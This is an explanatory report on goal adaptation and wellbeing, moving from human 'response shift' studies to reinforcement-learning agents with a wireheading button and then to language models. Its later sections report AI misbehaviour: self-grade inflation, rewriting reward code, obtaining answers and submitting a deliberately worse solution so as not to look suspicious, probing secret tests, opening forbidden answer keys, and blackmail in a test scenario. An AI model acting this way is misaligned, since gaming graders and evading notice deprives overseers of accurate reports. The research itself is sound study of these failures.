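People who let go of goals easily tend to be slightly less distressed, but they aren't noticeably happier or more satisfied with life. Those who find new goals tend to be less distressed and happier. The correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.26, for example, accounts for about 7 percent of the differences in well-being between people. Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality because most of the studies measured people only once, results varied widely, and journals may have been less likely to publish weak findings. When they looked only at experiments and studies that followed people over time, letting go was still associated with less distress, and finding new goals with less distress and more well-being.

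Unlike a chess program that switches to "return 1", people who give up a goal without replacing it seem to get little beyond some relief from frustration. One likely reason is that people have many goals, and giving up one doesn't satisfy the others. The older adults without new goals may still have wanted a purpose in life.

These studies also count some new plans as new goals. Riddell and colleagues include people who find another route to the same higher goal, like the would-be doctor who becomes a nurse.

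### What a 7 out of 10 can mean

Most of this research relies on people's ratings of their own lives, and illness can change how people make them. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, call this "response shift". *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* describes its three forms: patients can change what a given score means to them (*recalibration*), how much different parts of life matter to them (*reprioritization*), or their idea of what quality of life is (*reconceptualization*).

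Suppose the hill walker rated her life 7 out of 10 before her arthritis and rates it 7 again two years later. Her first rating was the average of 6 for her mobility and 8 for her friendships, which mattered equally to her. The arthritis then lowered her mobility to 4. If nothing else had changed, she would now rate her life (4 + 8)/2 = 6, so we have to explain the extra point.

| What else changed | Her rating now | How she would now rate her old life |
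|---|---|---|
| She moved the scale, and marks her knees at 6 because she compares herself with other patients | (6 + 8)/2 = 7 | 8, if she would now mark her old knees at 8 |
| She reordered her values, and friendships count three times as much as mobility | 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 | 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.5 |
| She has a new idea of a good life, which includes peace of mind, and rates hers at 9 | (4 + 8 + 9)/3 = 7 | Depends on how much peace of mind she had then |
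| Her friendships improved from 8 to 10 | (4 + 10)/2 = 7 | 7 |

She rates her life a 7 in every row, but only the last row is a straightforward improvement in her circumstances. If she reordered her values, she has modified her goals, and by her old values her life is still a 6. If she moved the scale, she may want the same things as before but give the same life a higher rating. This changes the measure, as when a robot's reward function starts to count a half-clean floor as clean. A new idea of a good life is harder to classify, because she may have come to value peace of mind or may have realised that she always did.

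Researchers often look for a moved scale by asking patients to rate their past again, as in the last column. If the walker now gives her old life an 8, she is probably using a different scale from the one on which she gave it a 7. But new values could also raise the rating, as the 7.5 shows, so this question can't separate the explanations without other evidence:

- To find out whether the scale has moved, someone could ask her how far she can walk before she has to stop. If she used to call ten kilometres "fairly good" and now says the same of two, it has.
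- To find out whether her values have changed, they could ask before and after the illness what she would give up for better knees, or look at how she spends her time and money.
- To find out whether her idea of a good life has changed, they could ask her on both occasions to list what makes a life go well.
- To find out whether her friendships have improved, they could ask her friends.

People who recover may also rate their lives during the illness lower than they did at the time. In one study, people with type 1 diabetes and kidney failure gave their quality of life an average rating of 5.23 before a pancreas and kidney transplant and 7 after it succeeded. When they looked back 5, 12 and 18 months after the operation, they rated their lives before it at 3.27, 3.14 and 3.05. The transplant improved their lives by about 1.8 points if we trust the original ratings, and by about 3.7 if we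 trust the first look back. The patients may have rated their lives generously while they were ill, then used the scale differently once they knew what health was like. Or they may have come to remember the illness as worse than it was, which *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* calls recall bias.

Peter Ubel, who worked on the dialysis study, and two colleagues argued in 2010 that researchers should drop the term "response shift" because it combines measurement errors, such as a moved scale, with real causes of a better or worse life. That seems right if the aim is to know whether patients are doing well. A moved scale gives no reason to think the walker is better off, while new values may make her more content with the life she has.

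The dialysis patients may also have used the mood scale differently, calling a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would have called only "slightly pleasant." Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it, because in their other work patients and healthy people disagreed even more about how bad a condition was when the points on the scale had clear definitions. Even a well-defined scale would show only that the patients felt good. To learn whether they had found new things to enjoy or stopped caring about some of what dialysis had taken from them, someone would have had to ask what they wanted before their kidneys failed.

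## Simulated agents with needs and expectations

Researchers can record every number inside a simulated agent, but nobody can look inside a dialysis patient to see which goals have changed. Researchers can measure unhappiness in two kinds of simulated learner. One has needs that keep growing, which it can silence by pressing a button. The other compares each reward with a standard that changes with its circumstances.

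### Reward as relief

The first kind gets its reward from relief. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value. The animal's *drive* is its distance from those ideals, and its reward is the fall in drive:

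reward = drive before − drive after.

They prove that an animal that maximises this reward also stays as close as it can to its ideal state over time, if it discounts the future. Without discounting, only the first and last states would count, so an animal that starved all day and ate in the evening would get the same total reward as one that ate right away.

*Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer's November 2026 study, uses a reward of this type to test whether a cap on reward prevents wireheading. The agents operate in small grid worlds. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is at most 1 and is higher the sooner the agent arrives.

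The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows at every step, for example by 1/160. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking something up or opening a door sets the matching need to 0. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. If the agent picked up the key immediately, the drive would fall to about 0.5 and the agent would get a reward of about 0.25.

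Some agents have a button, an extra action that sets all three needs to 0 without the agent having to pick up or open anything. An agent that presses it is wireheading. Its reward function still rewards relief, but the need levels used to compute the reward no longer reflect what the agent has done.

### Why the relief has a cap

Suppose the drive falls from 0.75 to 0.5, climbs to 0.6 and then drops to 0. The rewards are 0.25, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.75. In general, every drive level between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels:

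(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The drive can't go below 0, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. The button doesn't change this. A second press pays only for needs that have grown since the first one, and their growth has already cost the agent the same amount. With a discount factor γ, the total is

D₀ − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T.

Everything after D₀ is subtracted, so the cap still holds.

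An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75 per episode, however often it presses. Metoyer compared this with the rewards for solving the task on 200 layouts, using a growth rate of 1/160 and γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the goal earned at least 1.419 on every layout, and pressing the button once first earned at least 1.477. On the best routes in the comparison, the agent pressed the button once or twice and still solved the task.

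### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps each. The agents learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

In DoorKey, agents with the button usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15 percent of episodes. They collected 93 to 96 percent of the possible relief, and their needs stayed low. But they were unhappy as measured by total reward, which includes the task. Their total reward was about 0.7, less than half of what the best routes earned on the same layouts.

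These agents behaved close to randomly, unlike Olds's rats, which pressed compulsively. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press the button on 14 percent of steps, and the trained agents pressed it on 6 to 27 percent, depending on the settings. It is more accurate to say that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to wirehead.

The agents failed because of how they learned, since the reward favours solving the task. In an exact calculation on a simplified grid, the button adds only 0.012 to the best policy's total at a growth rate of 1/160. The formula for the gain from escaping describes an agent that can find its best option, but these agents failed at the task because of a button that would have added almost nothing if they had played well.

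Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, so it probably gets most of the relief before it has learned anything. From then on, the frequent small rewards mostly teach it when to press. PPO also rescales its learning signal within each batch of experience, and the many presses may outweigh the occasional success. The logs fit this explanation. Half the runs had reached the goal by about step 27,000, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to get there. The runs without rescaling can't show whether rescaling contributes to the failures, because even agents with no needs never learned DoorKey in those runs.

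The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't silence them. With rescaling on, DoorKey was solved in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, 20 of 20 when the agent also had needs, and 1 of 20 when it had both needs and the button that silenced them. The needs seem to have helped because they rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door. Needs that didn't return after being met worked about as well.

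### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer also charged agents for each press.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

On the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the button when the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, a single press is still barely worthwhile, but the learners kept pressing through long episodes and failed the task. At 0.1, every run solved the task, although more slowly than without the button. Metoyer had expected only about 3 of 20 runs to succeed.

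That was one of several failed predictions. Metoyer made most of the predictions before the training runs they concerned and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, 9 of which failed. One failed hypothesis was that agents without the button would exploit their needs in both tasks by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey, no run did this persistently when needs grew at a rate of 1/160, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. In the second task, 79 of 80 runs had stopped doing it by the end of training. A formula for how tempting the trick would be also wrongly predicted that making agents more short-sighted would nearly eliminate it. Instead, 7 of 10 runs still did it, the same as before.

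Repeatedly grabbing the key is reward hacking, because the agents really pick up the key and no reading is false. This kept one need low while the other two climbed towards their maximum, so the agents' total relief was negative.

The study covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. One untested setting controls how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that stayed close to random. Metoyer checked the best routes for an agent that knows the whole layout, but the learners saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. Agents without the button still learned to solve the task from this limited view, and an agent with the button could have done the same by ignoring it.

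### A snake that eats drugs

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave learning agents access to a drug in the video game Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid, here eight by eight squares, and the snake grows by one square with each seed it eats. The game ends if the snake hits a wall or its own body. The drug gives more reward than a seed but also makes the snake grow more, which makes the rest of the game harder.

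In one version, the drug gave 1.5 times as much reward as a seed and added 4 squares. In another, it gave 6 times as much and added 8. Agents in both versions ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference wasn't significant, and got less total reward than agents for whom the drug was worthless. Behzadan and colleagues think better exploration could solve the problem.

They also derive a condition that is supposed to guarantee addiction. If the drug's reward is k times a seed's, then (k − 1)/γ must exceed the number of squares the snake can still fill, which is 60 at the start. They write that the version with k = 6 meets this condition, but with their γ of 0.9 the left side is only about 5.6, and k would have to be above 55. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addiction could still occur at k = 6, but the experiment doesn't test the formula. Their formal definition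 is also odd, because it counts an agent as addicted when eating the drug has the higher value with all later rewards included, which makes eating it the right choice by the agent's own reward.

The snake doesn't corrupt anything, since the designers' own rule rewards it for taking the drug. But like the agents in DoorKey, it settles for an easy, frequent reward when a higher total is available.

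### A standard that follows experience

The second kind of agent has no button. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want, given that both habits make them less happy. They built agents that look for food on a grid and learn from a reward with three parts:

happiness = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − ρ).

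The reward r is 1 on the food square, 0 on ordinary squares and −1 on a few poisoned ones. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it has just taken, so the second part measures whether the reward exceeded the agent's expectations. The third part compares the reward with an aspiration level, ρ. For each type of agent, the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that brought in the most food. The table gives the average total of r over an agent's lifetime, including losses from poison.

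| Setting | Reward only | Expectations only | Comparison only | Expectations and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each meal (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. With ρ = 0.95, an empty square gives a happiness of −0.95, so the agent learns to avoid squares it has already visited and tries new ones, whose estimated value is still 0. An agent that learns from r alone gets 0 everywhere until it happens to find the food.

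Expectations help when the food moves. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent stays on the food square. An agent that learns from r alone comes to value the square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and after the food has gone it takes a long time to unlearn that. If the agent has both expectations and comparison, each with a weight of 1, its estimate settles where

Q = (1 − Q) + (1 − 0.95) + 0.99Q,

which gives about 1.04. When the food disappears, the agent's happiness on that square is about −2, so it soon leaves.

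The same sum shows how the agent gets used to its food. Its first visit gives it a happiness of 1.05. Once Q has reached 1.04, a visit gives it only about 0.01, although the food is as good as before. This resembles Daswani and Leike's measure of happiness, which falls to zero when an agent has learned what to expect. Their measure correlated at 0.56 with the happiness people reported during an experiment, but a model that simply added up past rewards did about as well, at 0.59.

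The agents that found the most food were usually somewhat unhappy. An agent with ρ = −0.1 gets a happiness of 0.1 on every empty square, so it keeps returning to squares it knows and will probably never find the food. But too much aspiration can make a good policy worse. On a larger grid, where each meal sent agents back to the start, some comparison-only agents began to avoid the food because they had come to value the starting squares so negatively.

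Dubey and colleagues also gave agents a choice of ten options whose payoffs drifted constantly. In the best strategy they found, agents raised their aspiration level at every step. These agents earned about 7 percent more than agents that learned from the payoffs alone, but their happiness kept falling. When ten good options were nearly equal, aspiration made agents unhappy without improving their choices.

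### Adding pain

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) subtracts a fourth term from this reward, the agent's estimate of the probability that it is in pain. The agent infers this probability from its own happiness, treating a negative value as a sign of harm and any other value as a sign that all is well.

The simulation has two versions. In "normal" pain, a sign of harm is eight times as likely when the agent is in pain as when it isn't, and pain tends to pass quickly. In "chronic" pain, signs of harm are equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so it learns nothing from them. An agent in chronic pain has an 80 percent chance of still being in pain at the next step, and one without pain has a 70 percent chance of being in pain. The agent's belief p that it is in pain therefore settles where p = 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), at about 0.78, and stays there whatever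 happens.

When the food moved, the best agents with reward and expectations but no pain spent an average of 2,371 of their 5,000 steps on the food. With normal pain this rose to 3,814, and with chronic pain to 4,215. But the total well-being of the agents with chronic pain over their lives was negative. Their well-being rose to about zero when they reached the food and dropped again when the food moved, so they set off to find it. Petrowski and Gašić compare this cycle to people taking painkillers or addictive drugs for brief relief.

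The comparison is loose, because these agents can get relief only by doing their task, which is to find real food. Chronic pain in this model is also only a constant penalty, much like a raised aspiration level. It made almost no difference to agents that learned by comparison (4,178 steps on the food with it and 4,171 without). It also does not always help, since the worst agents with reward and expectations had chronic pain too.

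### Is the moving standard an escape?

An agent in DoorKey acts on its own signal when it presses the button, whereas Dubey and colleagues' agents can't act on their standard. They update their expectations as they learn, but the designer chose the formula and its weights. Dubey and colleagues write that the agent "had no say in what reward function it received".

A fixed standard ρ also doesn't change which policy is best over lives of the same length, because it lowers the happiness of every step equally. It affects only how the agent learns. Lowering ρ is like moving the scale on which the hill walker rated her life. The expectations have a stronger effect. Once the estimates have settled, subtracting w₂·Q changes the agent's choices in the same way as replacing the discount factor γ with γ/(1 + w₂), so a weight of 0.1 lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. This makes the agent more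 short-sighted, but it still wants food.

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and Zakharov, 2021) describes simulated agents that receive no reward and learn to prefer what they experience. In a constant environment they develop firm preferences and act to satisfy them, while in a changeable one they remain unsure and keep exploring. This is closer to an adaptive preference, but it forms gradually, without the agents choosing it.

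### Choosing to want less

*How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* (Hartwig, Bhat and Peters, 2022) includes a calculation that comes closer to a chosen change of values. In it, a person prefers a stimulation level of 0 at work, on a scale from −15 to 15. Their present, boring job provides between −10 and −3, and a demanding job would provide 2 or 3. Each job has a *risk*, which measures how far its likely outcomes differ from those the person prefers.

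At first the demanding job has the lower risk. But the person can also flatten their preferences, so that levels far from 0 become more acceptable. Past a certain point, the boring job has the lower risk, and they stay where they are. To keep people from giving up their preferences too readily, the model adds a penalty of ln(1/h) for changing them, where h is the person's tendency to adapt. In this example, the change is worth making if h is above about 0.04, which means a penalty below about 3.2.

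This person judges the flattened preferences by how well they fit the available jobs, which is later-utility evaluation. Only the fee discourages the person from giving up the old preferences, much as the penalty for escaping discourages the robot in the dusty house from leaving. Hartwig and colleagues offer the model as an explanation of why some people get used to stress and others don't. However, the model only compares a few options on paper, and no agent in it learns.

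Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks what would stop an agent that picks its own goals from choosing "perpetual bliss", in which every situation is rewarding. He proposes that the agent seek goals that will turn out better than it expects. If V is the true value of pursuing a goal and V̂ is the agent's estimate, the goal is worth V − V̂. For perpetual bliss, this difference is zero once the agent has learned to predict its value.

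The same formula could make a new blissful goal look very attractive until the estimate catches up, so the agent might try it before moving on. The agent would also lose interest in useful goals it had mastered, which is a drawback in a cleaning robot. Gershman suggests giving some weight to V itself, which would preserve some of the value of mastered goals, but also of blissful ones. He hasn't yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm.

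### What a simulation would need

To simulate an agent that chooses to change its values, researchers would have to let its actions alter those values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) has suitable mathematics, in which a person's reward function depends on a mental state that can change. The agent would also need to predict how it will act after the change. A simple trial-and-error learner can't compare its current values with its later ones, because it learns from whatever reward it receives, and after the change that reward comes from the new function.

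An agent in Dubey and colleagues' grid could be given an action that makes every square count as food, after which it would stop looking for real food. If the agent would otherwise spend 84 percent of its steps on food, taking the action gains it 0.16 in reward per step by the values it would have afterward, but loses it 0.84 by the values it has now. If the researchers wall off the food, the gain rises to 1 and the loss falls to zero.

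The researchers could add a second action that falsifies the reading of r but leaves the agent's values unchanged, so that the agent has both escapes available. To find out which one it had taken, they could repair the reading, put food on the next square and see whether the agent went to get it. An agent that had only falsified the reading should still go for the food.

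## Language models that can raise their own score or mood

The agents in these grids could take only the actions their designers had listed. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write more of it, can produce almost any text, including a grade for its own work or new instructions for itself. Researchers can also ask it which of two options it prefers. They can therefore look for both wireheading and self-modification in language models, although it is harder to tell what, if anything, a model is trying to achieve.

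### Models that mark their own work

For *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise news articles in one sentence. Each task came in three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answered, and an outside measure of accuracy set its reward.
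- **Honest:** the model also gave its answer a grade from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was its reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds. On summarisation, the Llama model in the selfgrade condition soon earned a reward of about 0.95 per round, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

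Africa and Ting also prove that the best policy in the selfgrade condition is for a model to give itself full marks every time. A model whose honest grade would be 0.2 loses at least 0.8 each round it grades itself honestly.

The model's high grades are more revealing than its low accuracy. The reward in the selfgrade condition doesn't depend on the answer, so training doesn't encourage good summaries. The model didn't have to do worse work to get a high grade, and Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

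Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus average accuracy. On summarisation, inflation was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, where the grade didn't affect the reward. Control over the reward therefore added about 0.37, and the rest, more than half, was overconfidence that the models showed even without that incentive. Separating the grade from the reward removes the incentive to inflate, but it doesn't make the grades accurate.

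Inflation was only about 0.20 on the film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their scores more readily on ambiguous tasks because honest work is likely to score lower there, which would fit the formula for the gain from escaping. But a model that classifies 80 percent of reviews correctly can't inflate its score by more than 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

### From flattery to stolen answers

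Few developers would let a model set its own reward directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model would tamper with its reward if it had the opportunity. They trained it on a series of tasks where cheating earned reward, first by flattering users and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it access to the code of its own reward function. The model rewrote the code in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. The result drew attention because nobody had trained the model to rewrite its reward code.

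More recent models interfere with their grading more often. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, review several cases:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.
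- Versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training looked for the grading program or read it, in up to a third of samples on some tests.

Most of these cases are reward hacking, not wireheading, because a grader that marks a copied answer as right is still working correctly. They do show that models can find out how people score them and act on that information.

### Pictures that models prefer to a cure for cancer

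A model might also seek out inputs it likes, whether or not they bring any reward. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, looked for the inputs that models like most. The center's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that they tested 56 models and takes no position on whether any of the models is conscious.

The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping one user write good news or helping another commit fraud, and used the choices to calculate a score for each experience, positive for good ones and negative for bad ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixing code scored 0.70, tedious work −0.33, and a user's attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules −1.63. The models also rated their own mood from 1 to 7. Models with a tool for ending conversations used it more often in conversations that scored badly.

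The researchers next set out to make inputs with the highest possible score, which they call "euphorics". They used reinforcement learning to produce texts, one of which describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter and the smell of fresh bread. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an outside walk-through of the study, explains how they made image euphorics. They started with random noise and repeatedly changed every pixel slightly in whichever direction made the model prefer the image more. With one version of the Qwen model, the image scored higher than the best natural picture by about step 75 of 500.

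The finished images look like static to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a baby, or a Buddha in a garden. The researchers also had models rank images alongside 644 written descriptions. The models ranked the euphoric images above at least 97 percent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

The researchers had optimised the images only for the model's choices, but the models' average rating of their own mood also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed.

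In another experiment, a model chose among four options that looked the same. One led to euphoric images, one to attractive natural images, one to unattractive ones, and one to "dysphoric" images, which the researchers had optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three versions of Qwen picked the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice.

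Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models were also more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if someone promised them more euphorics. The effect was small, no more than 10 percentage points in most cases and usually below 5, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*.

The figures don't support calling the repeated choices "addiction-like", as the Center for AI Safety does, or writing of human-like levels of addiction, as Gioino does. An agent with stable preferences should choose the best of four free options nearly every time, and someone who takes the chocolate from a free tray on 82 days out of 100 probably just likes chocolate. People with addictions keep using a drug despite serious harm to themselves and often against their own wishes, whereas the models gave up only less attractive pictures.

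### Is choosing a euphoric wireheading?

No model in these experiments tampered with a reward signal or made the images. The rats that pressed levers for electric current hadn't implanted their own electrodes either, so who made the images matters less than whether the images raise a measure that normally depends on something else, as the current did.

The image may work as false evidence. The model would mistake the static for pandas and choose it because it likes pandas, which would put the model in a delusion box that somebody else controls. But it's hard to see why the model would choose a picture of pandas over a cure for cancer, when real photographs of appealing things scored lower than the static.

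The image might instead act more directly on an internal estimate of how well things are going, and there is evidence that models have one. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to navigate a maze whose rewards and punishments had no obvious meaning. The researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that accompanied punishment and induced it during unrelated tasks. The models began to describe themselves in negative terms, and words about failure became more likely. The maze training seems to have drawn on an estimate the models already had. If euphorics raise this estimate when nothing has improved, choosing them is close to wireheading.

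Or the model may genuinely prefer these images, as some people prefer abstract paintings. But an image that the researchers optimised for one model has little or no effect on another. A picture that really showed pandas, or that had some general appeal, should work on many models. An image that works on only one probably exploits a quirk in how that model processes pictures.

Researchers could test these explanations further by telling the model that the picture is noise designed to fool it and seeing whether the model still chooses the picture. They could also check whether the picture changes the internal estimate from the maze experiments before the model has described the picture.

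Another problem with the curing cancer comparison is that the models were only ranking a description against an image, and nobody's cure depended on the result. An agent that cared about the world would choose a real cure over looking at a picture, but a high rank for the image may be little evidence of what a model would do if its choice had real consequences.

### Can anyone measure a model's mood?

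Sceptics doubt that such preferences are worth measuring. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whom Gioino interviewed, points out that a model may be playing a character, writing what a helpful assistant would feel in the situation. Richard Ren, who worked on the Center's study, accepts that training may have taught models to sound upset or grateful. Wording also affects models' responses. In one of the two experiments in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), small changes to the set-up generally changed the model's responses, though some consistent patterns remained.

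Making models act on their choices gives somewhat better evidence. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform the one they picked. They avoided tedious work and favoured "leisure" tasks, whose ideal answers resemble what the model writes when free to write anything. Stronger models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and many of these had no obvious source in the training objectives. Like the robot that moves to a cleaner house, a model that picks the pleasanter task is neither wireheading nor modifying itself.

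Xiao and colleagues (2026) make a more fundamental criticism. They argue that the same development process produces both a model and the measures of its welfare. A company can create or remove signs of distress through ordinary training, and no failure in the outside world would reveal that a measure was wrong.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) try to answer this criticism in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They define functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with a model's estimate of how well it is doing by its goals. On this definition, the state exists only to the extent that it explains behaviour, so researchers can test for it independently by checking whether it predicts what the model does elsewhere. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that safety researchers should care about the result even if no model can feel anything. As evidence, they cite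 an experiment in which other researchers artificially strengthened a model's internal representation of desperation. The model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario rose from 22 to 72 percent, and its rate of reward hacking rose from 5 to 70 percent.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, by repeatedly rejecting its answers, however good they were. After four rejections of its replies to ordinary requests, another model rated its frustration at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in similar conversations without rejection. The researchers then gave Gemma a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved 65 percent of the time after seven rejections and 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points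 more often after rejections than after neutral replies.

This is about as close as the experiments come to the unhappy agent, because a model that was doing badly became more likely to use the forbidden answer key. But frustration may not be the cause. After seven failures, even a calm model would have reason to think that it could succeed only by using the key. Similarly, the robot in the dusty house gains more from escaping than the robot in the tidy flat.

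The other evidence is mixed. Each increase of one standard deviation in internal signs of frustration and desperation was associated with about 31 percent higher odds of misbehaviour. But when Jhaveri and colleagues directly strengthened the model's representation of desperation, misbehaviour fell slightly, by about as much as when they pushed the model in a random direction. They note that their pushes were small.

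The researchers also tried to make the model calmer. They trained it on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, written in a calm tone, and on examples of finding and fixing mistakes. This reduced its frustration at rejection without making it worse at correcting errors. Training it to have a joyful personality reduced frustration slightly more, but the share of planted errors it caught fell from 40.5 percent to 24.5 percent. Training it on documents that presented failure more positively harmed its ability to correct mistakes even more.

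The joyful model resembles someone who no longer notices an injury because their pain has been dulled. A low score is useful information, and a method that makes a model content may also make it worse at seeing what is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore recommend keeping these states within a safe range rather than making models as happy as possible.

### Does training on reward create a wish for reward?

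Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training a model on reward doesn't imply that the model wants reward. This report has so far used the word "reward" in a way that suggests it does.

In the common training methods that the essay covers, a model produces an output, a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model need not see the score or know that it exists. Training strengthens whatever led to the good output, which may be a habit, an interest in the task or a wish to help. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer that was rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would choose the reward alone over the pizza alone.

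The objection changes how we should read the experiment on self-grading. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner's essay covers. High grades earned high rewards, so the algorithm made high grades more likely. This can happen without the model wanting reward or understanding how it is trained, just as the simple learner keeps going back to the shower without knowing what a reward sensor is. The rarity of tampering in Denison and colleagues' experiment also fits Turner's view, since a model that wanted reward above all would probably have used more of its thousands of opportunities to tamper.

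But Turner has since given up one of his arguments, that an agent would acquire its main goals early in training, before it had learned anything about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a true reward optimizer.

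Højmark and colleagues, who work mostly at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test whether models care about their graders. The difficulty is that a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed:

1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and blog posts, set in a fictional world where the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
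2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did. A model that follows its developers should do what the leadership wants in both worlds, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader.

The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, and it correctly identified which in each case.

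They then applied it to versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
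| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Many other tests involved choices that hardly matter, such as whether a program should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents gave users and the leadership opposing preferences, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after someone trained it to cheat on tests. The grader's preferences shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86.

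These results are hard to explain if training produces only habits. If breaking promises were only a habit, its rate shouldn't drop from 87 to 9 percent because the model has read that graders value honesty. The late version of o3 had some internal process that tracked what the grader would reward and guided the model's behavior accordingly.

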